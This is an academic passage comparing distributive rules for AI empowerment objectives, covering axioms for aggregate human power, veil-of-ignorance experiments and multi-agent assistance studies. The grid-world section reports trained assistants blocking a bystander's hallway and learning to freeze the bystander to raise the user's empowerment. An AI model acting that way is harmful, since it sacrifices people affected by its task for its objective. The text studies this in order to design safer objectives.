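The parameter η penalizes variation over time. Suppose Dana and Emil both have four bits this year and none next year, or both have two bits in both years. P is 3 and then −1 in the uneven case, and 1 in both years in the steady case, so a plain sum of P ranks them equally. With η = 1 and no discounting, the uneven years score 2⁻³ + 2¹ = 2.125 and the steady years score 1.0, where lower is better. The parameter ρ similarly penalizes uncertainty about the future as a whole. Heitzig and Potham's axioms for these two steps also permit plain sums and averages, or even a preference for variation.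 They chose positive values for η and ρ because they want the system to reduce both kinds of variation.

Because this order combines people first, it favors equality at each moment and evaluates risk ex post. With ξ = 1, P is about −0.09 whenever one person has the boat and the other has nothing, whichever person has it. If we take the yearly bits as given, long-term power is therefore the same under fixed roles, taking turns and tossing a coin, so neither letting Emil have a turn nor holding Diamond's lottery improves the objective. Selling the boat makes P zero every year, which is better for any positive η and ρ.

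In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first computes each person's lifetime power, accounting for time and uncertainty, and then combines the results across people with ξ. The table compares the two orders for a single year, with η = ρ = 1. Lower scores are better.

| Option | People first, ξ = 1 | Lifetimes first, ξ = 1 | People first, ξ = 2 | Lifetimes first, ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
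| Dana gets the boat outright | 1.0625 | 1.0625 | 1.004 | 1.004 |
| Dana and Emil toss for it | 1.0625 | 1.0625 | 1.004 | 0.564 |
| They sell it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When all three parameters are 1, the order makes no difference because both orders add up the same terms. With ξ = 2, the lifetimes-first order ranks the toss far above giving Dana the boat outright, as Diamond would. It also ranks taking turns above fixed roles if ξ × ρ is greater than 1. But if ξ is below 1, it ranks the toss below giving Dana the boat, which no defender of fair lotteries could accept.

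Computing lifetimes first favors whole lives and prospects, but it discounts each person's prospect for risk before comparing people, rather than using expected bits alone. That is why selling still comes first in the table. If η × ρ is below about 0.88, tossing is better than selling whatever ξ is, because Dana and Emil have identical prospects. η and ρ apply to risks within one life and ξ applies to the comparison between lives, which is close to the separation that Otsuka and Voorhoeve want.

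One of Broome's two coin-toss plans leaves two people equal, with either one bit each or three bits each. The other always leaves them unequal, one with one bit and the other with three. Prioritarians are indifferent between the plans, but the people-first order ranks them equally only if η × ρ = 1. If the product is larger, the unequal plan ranks higher because it avoids the chance that both people have only one bit. A designer who raises ρ to make the system more cautious therefore also increases the inequality it will accept.

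Heitzig and Potham say their reasons for combining people first are pragmatic. This order provides a measure of humanity's present power, which one can use to compare generations or to limit what the system may do. It also yields a reward for each moment, which suits reinforcement learning. And they find it more common in applied economics, such as climate economics, while welfare philosophers tend to combine each person's lifetime first. These are good reasons for an engineer, but they don't show that Emil's complaint is no stronger if he never gets the boat than if he gets it next year.

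The measure of individual power partly makes up for this because it includes goals that people may be able to reach later. If Emil will get the boat next year and the measure discounts delayed goals by 10% a year, he can already count 16 goals at 0.9 each. With ζ = 2, that is 16 × 0.81 ≈ 13 effective goals, or about 3.7 bits, instead of zero. While a coin is in the air, 16 goals with a probability of one half give each person about two bits. Taking turns therefore scores better than fixed roles, and a coin toss raises the score until the result is known. Neither helps with a goal tied to a particular day, such as reaching the mainland for a funeral on Friday.

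## What people choose when asked to pick a rule

Dana and Emil's coin toss for the boat resembles a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Rawls, who called this the "veil of ignorance", argued that they would choose maximin, the rule that makes the worst-off position as good as possible. Harsanyi argued that they would choose the highest average, because anyone with an equal chance of each position can expect to get the average. Since the 1980s, researchers have put such choices to real people, usually with small amounts of money at stake.

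### Income rules for groups of students

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe experiments with groups of five students at three North American universities and one in Warsaw. A booklet showed the students several ways to distribute household income:

| Distribution | Richest class | Second class | Middle class | Fourth class | Poorest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $27,000 | $24,000 | $13,000 | $12,000 |
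| 2 | $28,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 | $13,000 |
| 3 | $31,000 | $24,000 | $21,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 | $15,000 |

It also described four rules. If the five classes are the same size, each rule can select a different distribution:

- The highest average selects distribution 1.
- The highest floor, which is maximin, selects distribution 4.
- The highest average with a guaranteed floor of, say, $13,000 selects distribution 3.
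- The highest average with a gap of at most, say, $15,000 between richest and poorest selects distribution 2.

In the basic version, students had to pass a test on the rules. They then applied the rules in four practice rounds, drawing a slip from a bag to learn their income class and earning $1 for every $10,000 of income. Next, the group spent about 25 minutes on average discussing which rule should govern a larger payment. Students could propose rules of their own, and the group had to choose one unanimously by secret ballot. If the group failed to agree, the researchers picked a distribution at random.

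Of the 81 groups that agreed on a rule, about 78% chose the highest average with a guaranteed floor, ten chose the plain average, and one chose maximin. Seven other groups failed to agree. All seven were in Warsaw, where the researchers had mistakenly cut off the discussion after five minutes.

Three Polish researchers replicated the experiments in Warsaw. Nine of the 12 student groups that reached agreement there chose a floor, as did all 14 North American groups under the same basic conditions. The groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. The Polish groups set theirs at $19,733 on average, while the averages at the North American universities were between $10,000 and $11,300.

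The level of the floor matters just as much for Ana, Ben and Chloe. Maximizing the average selects C with a floor of one bit and D with a floor of two bits. The priority view also selects C when ξ = 1 and D when ξ = 2. The booklet did not list a rule that gives extra but limited weight to the worse off, so the vote for a floor doesn't show that people prefer sufficiency to priority.

The booklet also made maximin unattractive by describing it as a rule under which nobody's income can rise unless the poorest gain too. That rule would forbid the move from E to D, which gives Chloe her third bit, but leximin allows it. Some of the groups that rejected maximin might have accepted leximin.

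The students' reasons were mixed. One wanted everyone to have "the basic things" and added, "After that I don't really care", which is close to Frankfurt's view. Many worried that a high floor would discourage work. That worry is a good reason to expect lower incomes under maximin, but not to prefer distribution 3 to distribution 4, since the incomes in the table were already fixed. Others wanted to support only people who can't take care of themselves, raising the question of responsibility unprompted.

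Their choices may also reflect how they felt about risk to themselves. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who compared a floor to fire insurance. People insure a house to rule out a calamity, not to make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, similarly points out that not knowing one's identity doesn't by itself establish priority for the worst off, because the conclusion depends on assumptions about risk.

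### Whether support lasts

Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested whether people would still support a floor once they had to pay for it. They had some groups correct spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, paid people for the errors they found, then taxed the higher earners to bring everyone else up to the floor. After three rounds, 66 of 105 participants ranked the floor rule first, compared with 68 before they started. Taxpayers were about as satisfied with the rule at the end as at the beginning.

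In ten of the 21 groups, the researchers imposed the floor rule instead of letting the participants choose it. Participants in those groups were less confident in their ranking of the rules than those who had chosen a rule, but the floor was still their favorite. This is some evidence against Nozick's expectation that redistribution will lose support once people know what they have earned. However, the participants paid only a few dollars in tax on an afternoon's work, which is much easier than paying tax on a salary for thirty years.

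### A principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were computer bots, though most participants believed they were people. Each participant chose one of two principles for an AI assistant that would also harvest trees for the group. It could help the most disadvantaged members, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

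Most of those who didn't know their field chose to help the worst off. In a study with 890 people, the odds of choosing this principle were 2.6 times as high among people behind the veil of ignorance, who didn't know their position, as among those who did. For example, if half of the informed group had chosen it, 72% of the group behind the veil would have. The odds ratio was 2.2 when participants played the harvesting game in real time. But when the researchers labeled the principles only "A" and "B" and showed their effects in bar charts, they found no reliable difference between the groups.

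This result is compatible with the very different one from the student groups, because Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles. Anyone who wanted a floor and then the largest harvest had to give up one of them. They suggest testing such mixed rules in future work.

After the round, the researchers gave each participant a new random field and asked which principle they would choose next time. In the study with 890 people, among those who had chosen to help the worst off and benefited from it, but would now gain by switching, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest and would now gain by switching, only 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, and 33% of those who had known their field.

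The veil may not explain all of the difference between 66% and 30%. Someone who knows that her field is sparse can choose to help the worst off only for her own benefit, and she then has no reason to keep that choice after moving to a dense field. The extra round was also hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by sticking to a principle. The spelling task tested this harder, because people actually paid the tax.

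Weidinger and colleagues think that fairness influenced these choices more than caution did. In their first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and mentions of fairness for 51.2%. But participants explained their choices only after the round, and people who have helped the worst off are likely to call this fair whatever their actual reason was. In another study, the veil still made participants more likely to help the worst off when they had been told that the other members were bots. This is hard to explain by fairness, since participants believed there was nobody else in the group to treat fairly.

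### Drinks for two guests

A third way to study these judgments is to ask people what someone else should do. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, described a hotel manager who can serve only one kind of drink to two guests. Participants saw how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks, and picked one. In this problem, each drink is the best according to a different rule:

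| Drink | Enjoyment of the two guests | Sum | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 7 | Least inequality |
| 2 | 5 and 8 | 13 | Maximin |
| 3 | 4 and 11 | 15 | Highest sum |
| 4 | 2 and 12 | 14 | Highest level for any one guest |

Each participant solved 20 problems. A statistical model then estimated the weights on the four rules that made that participant's answers most likely. The table shows how many participants gave the greatest weight to each rule in different versions of the story.

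| Version | Participants | Maximin | Highest sum | Least inequality | Highest single level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 36 | 83% | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| Robot manager | 35 | 63% | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Robot serving friends | 35 | 83% | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Robot serving strangers | 34 | 71% | 6% | 6% | 18% |
| Participant is a guest but doesn't know which | 33 | 48% | 18% | 6% | 27% |

Maximin fit best in every version, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. Still, fewer people favored the worse-off guest when they might be either guest themselves. One participant reasoned that "one of us might as well be very happy".

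This result is compatible with Weidinger and colleagues' finding that the veil makes people favor the worst off more, because the two studies used different comparison groups. Weidinger and colleagues compared people behind the veil with people who knew their own interests, while Gates and colleagues compared them with outsiders who had nothing at stake. The results could both be explained if people behind the veil are less selfish than those who know their position, but more willing to gamble than those who decide for others. The samples are too small and the tasks too different to confirm this.

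The model could not be used to detect the priority view because it included only four rules. If we apply the exponential sum to the guests' enjoyment, any ξ above about 0.32 selects drink 2, the same drink as maximin. Using the square root instead selects drink 3. People who chose drink 2 therefore gave the worse-off guest considerable weight, but they may also have given some weight to the other guest's gains, which maximin ignores.

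In a further experiment, the manager served the same two guests two or three times. Maximin described the choices of 87% of participants with two drinks and 71% with three when applied to each guest's total enjoyment, but only between 38% and 62% when applied to each drink separately. Participants apparently let a guest do badly with one drink if the next one made up for it, much as people who compare whole lives do.

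Gates and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which strict equality did better. Participants whom Herreiner and Puppe asked to divide several items preferred enjoyment levels of 49 and 48 to levels of 49 and 53. This is leveling down, since one person loses five and nobody gains. They also preferred three people at 45 each to levels of 48, 60 and 52, where all three have more. The task may explain some of this. In the first case, the more equal division also gave both people the same number of items. In the second, participants had to add up the values of items for three people and may have missed the better division.

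The results can also depend on who takes part. Engelmann and Strobel found considerable support for the highest total, but when Fehr and colleagues repeated the study with people who had not studied economics, far fewer chose it.

### What language models choose

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, using groups of language-model agents in place of students. Like the students, the agents favored the highest average with a floor, but more of their groups agreed on it. Their choices also varied with the underlying model and with the language in which the researchers described each agent's character.

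Training may partly explain the agreement. Neuman warns that training can reward models for recommending compromise, and that a single moderate answer may hide several incompatible human positions. A floor combined with the highest average is the obvious compromise among the four rules, and the models' training data may well have included descriptions of the original experiment.

On other tasks, language models agree less with people. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) found that the models it tested did not match human preferences when dividing resources, and failed to use money to reduce inequality. Some behaved very differently when they could pick from a list of divisions instead of producing one. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), five models were shown how one player split $30 with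 another, and could give up part of their own reward to cancel the first player's earnings. DeepSeek-v3 often punished unequal splits, and Qwen-2.5 rarely did. A developer who lets a language model choose the rule may therefore get a different rule after changing the model or the form of the question.

### Popular rules and right rules

Frohlich and Oppenheimer believe that their results have moral weight. They argue that people who don't know their own position have to reason impartially, and that what they agree on then has a claim to be fair. In support, they point out that Polish and North American students chose alike despite their different backgrounds and attitudes.

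The argument fails if ignorance makes people careful about themselves rather than impartial toward others. Someone behind the veil weighs his own prospects, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it is reasonable in that case to maximize expected well-being. They think choices behind the veil would give the worst off less than justice requires, because nobody there has to justify one person's loss by another's gain.

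Weidinger and colleagues accept that what people choose cannot conclusively settle which principles are right. Deck and colleagues also warn against inferring what ought to be done from what people or models choose. A majority can support a discriminatory policy, and people who have learned to expect little may ask for little. But a government or a developer also needs to know whether people will accept a rule and keep accepting it when it leaves them worse off. The experiments are better evidence on that question, and they suggest that people would resist a rule that gives no special weight to the worst off.

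It is uncertain how far these results apply to capability, because the participants distributed income, trees or enjoyment. People get different amounts of capability from the same income, and options are harder to transfer than money. The kind of good can also change people's answers. Gates and colleagues report that when Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked people to divide fruit, the answers depended on whether the recipients needed it or merely liked it. People might insist on a minimum for everyone when distributing access to a doctor, but accept whichever distribution gives the highest total when distributing a choice of films.

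## What single-user and summed empowerment objectives do

The participants in the veil-of-ignorance studies chose a principle for an AI assistant. In practice, a developer usually chooses what an assistant maximizes, perhaps without thinking of this as a distributive rule. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, describes a way to find the rule. If an action changes each person's welfare slightly, the change in social welfare is

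ω₁ × dV₁ + ω₂ × dV₂ + ω₃ × dV₃ + …

Here dV is a person's gain or loss, and ω is the weight the objective gives that person's welfare. One can also work backward from someone's choices to the weights that would justify them. An objective that includes only one user's power gives that user a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. A plain sum gives everyone it includes a weight of 1, but someone still has to decide whom to include. Kasy asks, for example, whether people in other countries, future generations and animals should count.

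The table shows which of the five states an assistant would bring about under four such objectives.

| The assistant maximizes | Best state | Ana, Ben and Chloe's bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's power | D and E tie | 2, 2, 3 or 2, 2, 2 |
| Ben's power | B | 0, 5, 5 |
| Chloe's power | A | 0, 3, 9 |
| The sum of all three | A | 0, 3, 9 |

Maximizing one user's power violates anonymity, because the best state depends on which person the assistant serves. It also violates the Pareto principle. An assistant that works only for Ana has no reason to prefer D to E, although Chloe has one more bit in D and nobody has less.

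The sum satisfies both conditions but violates the Pigou–Dalton principle when empowerment is measured in bits, since it would rank A equal to a state in which all three people had four bits. In terms of attainable goals, however, the sum favors people with few options.

Maximizing summed empowerment favors people who gain more from help, much as maximizing summed utility favors Sen's "pleasure-wizard". Suppose an hour of the assistant's time would give Chloe, who is good with computers, one more bit of empowerment but would give Ana only half a bit. An assistant that maximizes the sum will help Chloe for as long as she gains more from an hour than Ana does.

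### Assistants with one user

Much of the research on empowering people has considered one person at a time. *AvE* (2020), short for "Assistance via Empowerment", adds a measure of the user's empowerment to the reward from which an assistant learns. In one illustration, a robot that hasn't been told where a person wants to go calculates that opening two more doors would increase that person's empowerment. The method also helped real users, although it did not outperform an assistant that had been given their goal.

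*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* builds on this idea with an assistant that tries to maximize how much a person's actions influence what happens. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the approach to language models that help with programming. The models were fine-tuned on competition programming data and tested with a simulated programmer. Those trained to empower the programmer solved more problems on the first attempt than any of the alternatives.

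A coding assistant could give one programmer more options by rewriting a shared library in a way that breaks a colleague's program. A score based only on the first programmer's work would not reflect the colleague's loss. This problem does not arise if the user is alone.

### Bystanders in a grid

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* that earlier work assumed one-to-one interactions, while assistive technologies often operate around caregivers and family members. For example, a robot that moves a table to make room for a patient's wheelchair may block the patient's daughter from reaching the kitchen.

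They and a fourth colleague, Zhang, tested this in a simulation study first posted in November 2025. A user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander follow the shortest path to their goals, and one person's success doesn't reduce the other's reward. The assistant learns by trial and error over many 50-step episodes.

The researchers estimate a person's empowerment from how much the person's first move affects their final position. For each possible first move, they simulate many episodes in which the person makes that move and everyone then moves at random. They then compute the mutual information between the first move and the final position, which is the number of bits of information that one provides about the other.

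If we look only one step ahead, moves in four directions work like the four buttons described earlier: a person has two bits on an open square and none with boxes on all four sides. In a dead end with one open side, the person has about 0.81 bits. (The channel capacity would be one bit there, because it assumes the most informative mix of moves, whereas the estimate gives all four moves equal probability.)

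The study defines "bystander disempowerment" as the bystander's empowerment over time being lower than it would be under a reference assistant, which acts at random in the experiments. The study also proves a sufficient condition for disempowerment. Suppose the trained assistant makes five more moves than the reference assistant that help the user at the bystander's expense, and each costs the bystander at least 0.2 units of empowerment. If everything else it does differently gives back at most 0.6 units, the bystander loses at least 0.4. This result is little more than arithmetic, and the experiments were needed to find out how often such losses occur.

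The researchers generated 400 layouts in four conditions, which differed in factors such as whether the assistant had a body and what it could do to the boxes. The table shows how often two kinds of assistant disempowered the bystander.

| Condition | Assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment | Assistant that infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 49% |
| Second | 56% | 61% |
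| Third | 31% | 58% |
| Fourth | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that inferred the user's goal did worse in every condition, so the problem doesn't seem specific to empowerment as a metric. Both assistants give the bystander zero weight, and learning more about what the user wants does not change that.

In one of the study's example grids, the assistant pushes a box aside to free the user, and the box blocks the hallway the bystander has to leave through. The assistant never pulls the box back, because freeing the bystander would not increase the user's empowerment. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping out of the way without moving the box. This choice resembles the tie between D and E. Every rule compared so far would at least allow the assistant to step aside, and any positive weight for the bystander would favor doing so.

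In another example, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It helped the user less than before but harmed the bystander about as much, so making an assistant weaker does not necessarily make it safer for other people. In a version where the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, it did so more often as training went on. Its objective did not reward harming the bystander, but freezing them was correlated with higher empowerment for the user.

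These percentages don't measure how often an assistant would harm bystanders in ordinary homes. The program that generated the layouts placed the user where boxes could trap them and kept the other boxes off the bystander's path, so the user had a lot to gain and the bystander had a lot to lose. The researchers note that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time.

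A loss to a bystander does not always make a distribution worse. If the user goes from zero bits to two and the bystander goes from four to three, the bystander is disempowered under the study's definition. But the total rises from four bits to five, the worse-off person gains, and the gap shrinks from four bits to one. The change is therefore an improvement under the plain sum, the priority view and strict equality, though none of the three gives a reason to block the hallway.

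Whether an assistant counts as disempowering a bystander also depends on the reference assistant it is compared with. Suppose a bystander is already trapped, and an assistant acting at random would sometimes free them by accident. Compared with that assistant, a trained assistant that leaves the bystander trapped counts as disempowering them, although it has taken nothing away. That seems reasonable if it could easily have helped, but the bystander has a different complaint from someone whose way out the assistant has blocked.

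### Adding up both people's empowerment

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers call this the joint objective and tested it on 110 variations of one grid. They moved the goals and a key that people had to pick up first, but kept the walls, boxes and starting positions the same. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the variations. In the other four, a goal in the hallway prevented the assistant from blocking the way with a box.

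In these 106 layouts, the joint objective worked better than the researchers expected. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no statistically significant effect in the rest. But averaged over all 106, the user received significantly less reward, and the bystander significantly more, than with an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment. In one layout that the researchers examined more closely, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

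The result shows that including someone in the objective can protect that person even if the assistant knows nothing about their goals. It is weaker evidence about how general the effect is, because it comes from 106 variations of a single floor plan rather than from different buildings.

Whether the user's loss is a drawback of the joint objective depends on whom the assistant is meant to serve. The researchers suggest that an assistant may fit society's values better if it accepts a lower reward for its user to protect a bystander. They also say there is no ground truth for the weights.

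The scores depend on the weights. Suppose the assistant works for Ana and gives her power a weight of 1, and gives Ben's and Chloe's power a weight of w each. The scores are then 12w for A, 10w for B, 1 + 10w for C, 2 + 5w for D and 2 + 4w for E.

| Weight of Ben and of Chloe | Best state | Ana's bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D and E tie | 2 |
| Between 0 and 0.2 | D | 2 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.5 | C | 1 |
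| Above 0.5 | A | 0 |

So if Ben and Chloe each count for more than half as much as Ana, her own assistant will leave her with no choice. Following Kasy, we can also infer the weights from what the assistant does. If it brings about C when all five states are available, its developer has in effect given Ben and Chloe each between a fifth and a half of Ana's weight, even if the developer never thought about it.

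The number of bystanders also matters. In a sum with equal weights, a gain of a hundredth of a bit for each of 201 other people outweighs a loss of two bits for the user. Almost nobody would buy an assistant that made this trade, and it would also be bad under most rules that favor the worse off if the other people already had plenty of options. The experiment involved only two people, so it couldn't reveal this problem. The researchers also doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, since the assistant has to know what actions are available to each of them.

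The joint objective also gave no extra weight to the person with less empowerment. Suppose an assistant can either give two bits each to the user and the bystander, or give one to the user and four to the bystander. The second option has the higher sum, five bits against four. The first is better under the priority view with ξ = 1, scoring 0.5 against about 0.56, where lower is better. Since the user often started out trapped, a priority rule might have protected the bystander with less loss to the user. The experiment does not show whether it would have. Heitzig and Potham build such inequality aversion into their objective but have not yet tested it in a comparable experiment.

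### Empowering a group as a whole

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) uses "joint empowerment" for a different measure, the influence that all agents' combined actions have on the state of the world, as though the group were "a single organism". The paper adds this measure to the ordinary task reward to train software agents that cooperate on a shared task. A practical advantage is that the computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents, while measuring each agent's influence on every other agent takes a number of calculations that grows with the square of that number.

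The group's empowerment can be higher or lower than the sum of its members'. Suppose a gate opens only if Dana and Emil both push it. If each assumes the other won't push, neither can open it, so their individual empowerments add up to zero. Together they can choose whether it opens, so the group has one bit. Now suppose either of them can turn on a lamp, and each assumes the other will leave it off. Each then has one bit, for a sum of two, but the group has only one because the lamp is either on or off.

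The group measure therefore includes what people can achieve by cooperating and counts shared control only once. But like the sum, it doesn't depend on who has the influence. The group has 12 bits if Chloe can choose among 4,096 outcomes by herself and Ana and Ben can't affect anything, and also if each of the three can choose independently among 16 outcomes. This matters a great deal for people but little for software agents that share a reward, since none of those agents has a claim of its own.

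### Helping one person without harming another

Yang and colleagues, who study caregiving, report developing and testing versions of empowerment for several people that let an assistant empower one person without harming another. Their one-page abstract gives no formulas or figures, so it is unclear how closely these versions resemble the joint objective, which reduced the user's reward.

One way to achieve this aim would be to maximize the user's power, provided that nobody else has less than before. The assistant could then free the user, but not by blocking the hallway. The rule is attractive for someone who needs care at home, because family members would not have to worry that each improvement for the patient might leave them with less power.

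But the condition protects whatever distribution people start with. If Ana, Ben and Chloe are in state A and the assistant works for Ana, it can't give her even one more bit, because moving to any of the other four states would take away at least three of Chloe's nine bits.

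## The rule that follows from axioms for human power

To help Ana in state A, an assistant has to take options from Chloe. Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that allows this, at a rate that depends on how much power each of them has. If I is a person's power in bits, the aggregate power of a population at one moment is

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + 2^(−ξI₃) + …),

with one term for each person. The sum in brackets is the exponential priority sum, and P rises when that sum falls, so P ranks the five states as the priority view does. With ξ = 1, P is about 0.79 in C, 0.68 in D, 0.42 in E, −0.09 in B and −0.17 in A.

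Heitzig and Potham (2025) had already weighted people this way in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, where they called the exponential form a "natural choice" and set ξ at 1. In the 2026 paper they derive the form from axioms and leave ξ open. The agreement between the formula and the axioms is unsurprising, because the formula came first. The derivation is still useful because anyone who rejects the formula must also reject at least one axiom and can see which one.

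### From goals to bits

Heitzig and Potham also derive their formula for one person's power, I, from axioms. I is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of C^ζ over goals, where C is the person's chance of attaining each goal. One axiom reverses the Pigou–Dalton principle by requiring a person's power to rise when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one.

Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of getting each of two jobs if she applies for it. With ζ = 2, the jobs add 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to her effective number of goals. If her chances were instead 90% and 10%, the jobs would add 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The measure therefore favors inequality among one person's goals, while P favors equality among people. These are consistent because a reliable option helps the woman plan, and making the other job less likely gives no one else a complaint, but Ana does have a complaint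 if her prospects get worse so that Chloe's can improve.

The suggested value, ζ = 2, comes from a symmetry argument. Someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes has three bits of power. If a fair lottery picks the outcome whatever the person does, each C is ⅛ and power is log₂ (8 × (⅛)^ζ), or 3 − 3ζ. With ζ = 2, that is −3 bits, as far below zero as full control is above it.

But another condition, coverage, rules out negative values. It requires that every state of the world, including the present one, satisfy at least one of a person's possible goals. Each person has therefore already attained at least one goal, which contributes 1 to the sum, so nobody's power can fall below zero. The argument for ζ = 2 works only if we set coverage aside. Coverage also creates a problem for one of the axioms about people.

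### Nine axioms and what they exclude

The table lists the axioms for P with their labels in the paper. The last column gives the rules that each one excludes.

| Axiom | Requirement | Excluded rules |
|---|---|---|
| P0, individualism | P depends only on each person's power | Measures of a group's joint power; rules that consider how someone lost options |
| P1, anonymity | Swapping people's names changes nothing | Serving a single user |
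| P2, monotonicity and continuity | P rises whenever one person's power rises, and never jumps | Strict equality, maximin, headcounts, shortfalls, leximin |
| P3, separability | People who fare the same in both states don't affect the ranking | Concern with relative position |
| P4, disempowerment focus | Adding an all-powerful person doesn't change P | The plain sum and the average |
| P5, delay invariance | Delaying all goals alike doesn't change the ranking | Rules that treat some level as special |
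| P6, Pigou–Dalton | Moving power from a more powerful to a less powerful person, without reversing their order, raises P | The plain sum; rules that favor the better off |
| P7, limited trade-off | For some losses to one person, no gain to an equally powerful person can make up | The plain sum and any other weighting without an upper limit |
| P8, additivity | If there is only one person, P from independent choices adds up | None |

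Strict equality fails monotonicity because it ranks D below E. A headcount with a threshold of five bits also fails it, because the count stays the same when Chloe goes from five bits to six. Leximin fails only continuity. On a continuous scale of power, no function that assigns each distribution a single number can reproduce leximin's ranking.

Some egalitarian rules pass these tests. For example, the total times one minus the Gini coefficient rises whenever anyone gains, and it changes smoothly. Separability excludes this rule because it weights people by rank, which depends on how others fare. An egalitarian who thinks relative position matters can therefore reject P3 and still accept everything before it. Heitzig and Potham take separability from welfare theory and don't argue for it in the 2026 paper. In the 2025 paper, they mention the practical advantage that a system can learn a sum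 over many people from random samples. This is a good reason to want separability in an algorithm, but it doesn't show that Ana's standing relative to Chloe is morally irrelevant.

Individualism and anonymity together exclude luck egalitarianism, since P is the same whether Ana lost her options in a flood or by gambling. Individualism also leaves out some of what people can do together. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative that would measure every group's collective power and base P on all of these numbers. They leave for later work how far people can affect one another's power, so the axioms don't settle whether Chloe's ability to stop Ana's ferry counts against a state in which she never uses it.

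### Which axiom favors the worse off

The proof has five steps:

1. By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, P0 to P3 imply that P ranks states by a sum of f(I) over all people, where f is continuous and always rises with power.
2. P4 implies that f approaches zero as a person's power grows without limit. Since f always rises, it is negative at every finite level.
3. P5 leaves three possible shapes for f: a straight line, an exponential that rises ever faster, and an exponential that levels off.
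4. Either P6 or P7 selects the exponential that levels off, −2^(−ξI).
5. P8 adds the logarithm in front of the sum, which fixes the unit without affecting the ranking.

Step 4 is unnecessary because step 2 has already excluded the straight line and the exponential that rises ever faster, which have no upper limit. The Pigou–Dalton principle therefore adds nothing to the derivation once the other axioms are in place. The inequality aversion follows from P4 and P5, neither of which involves moving power from one person to another.

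P4 can have this effect because it limits how much anyone's gains can contribute. If f can never rise above zero, all the options Chloe could still gain can together add at most the distance from her present score to zero. Further bits must eventually add very little, even though each one doubles the number of goals she can attain.

P4 isn't sufficient by itself, however. Consider

f(I) = −1 / (1 + 2^(I − 5)),

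which is a smoothed version of a headcount with a threshold of five bits. It rises slowly at low levels, fastest at five bits, and slowly again above that. It satisfies P0 to P4. It even satisfies P7, because two people with six bits each score −0.67 together, while one person with no bits scores −0.97 alone, so nothing the other person gains can make up for a fall from six bits to zero. In fact P7 always follows from the first five axioms.

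Yet this rule violates Pigou–Dalton. If Ana has no bits and Ben has four, their combined score is −1.64. If Ben gives Ana two bits, it falls to −1.78, so the transfer is worse under this rule. Only P5 prevents this, by excluding rules that treat five bits as special.

Pigou–Dalton could also replace P4. For a fixed number of people, P5 and Pigou–Dalton together select the exponential that levels off, and this doesn't require an imaginary all-powerful person. A designer can therefore reach the same ranking in two ways, but they have different consequences when the number of people varies.

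This doesn't make the theorem false, but it affects how persuasive the theorem should be. Heitzig and Potham say that they want strong inequality aversion and that the most powerful people should have no weight in the limit, and P4 expresses that aim. Someone who thinks a bit is worth the same to everyone will reject P4 as readily as Pigou–Dalton, and the derivation gives them no independent reason to reconsider.

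### Delay and thresholds

Suppose everything starts to take longer, so that every C halves. With ζ = 2, each C² falls to a quarter, so everyone loses two bits. Delay invariance requires the ranking of states to stay the same. The proof uses the more general requirement that subtracting the same number of bits from everyone never changes a ranking.

Advocates of sufficiency have reason to object to this. With ξ = 1, the rule ranks C, with bits of 1, 4 and 6, above D, with 2, 2 and 3. It must therefore still favor the first state when everyone has five more bits, ranking (6, 9, 11) above (7, 7, 8). Someone who thinks that two bits are enough will disagree about the lower pair, since everyone has enough in D but Ana does not in C. In the higher pair everyone has enough, so this reason for preferring the more equal state no longer applies. Any view with a threshold allows such reversals, because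 people can cross the threshold when everyone gains or loses the same amount.

The argument for P5 is that an assistant shouldn't change its mind about who needs help just because everything takes longer for everyone. That is plausible when everyone has plenty of options, but if the delay leaves Ana without enough, it seems reasonable for the assistant to reconsider.

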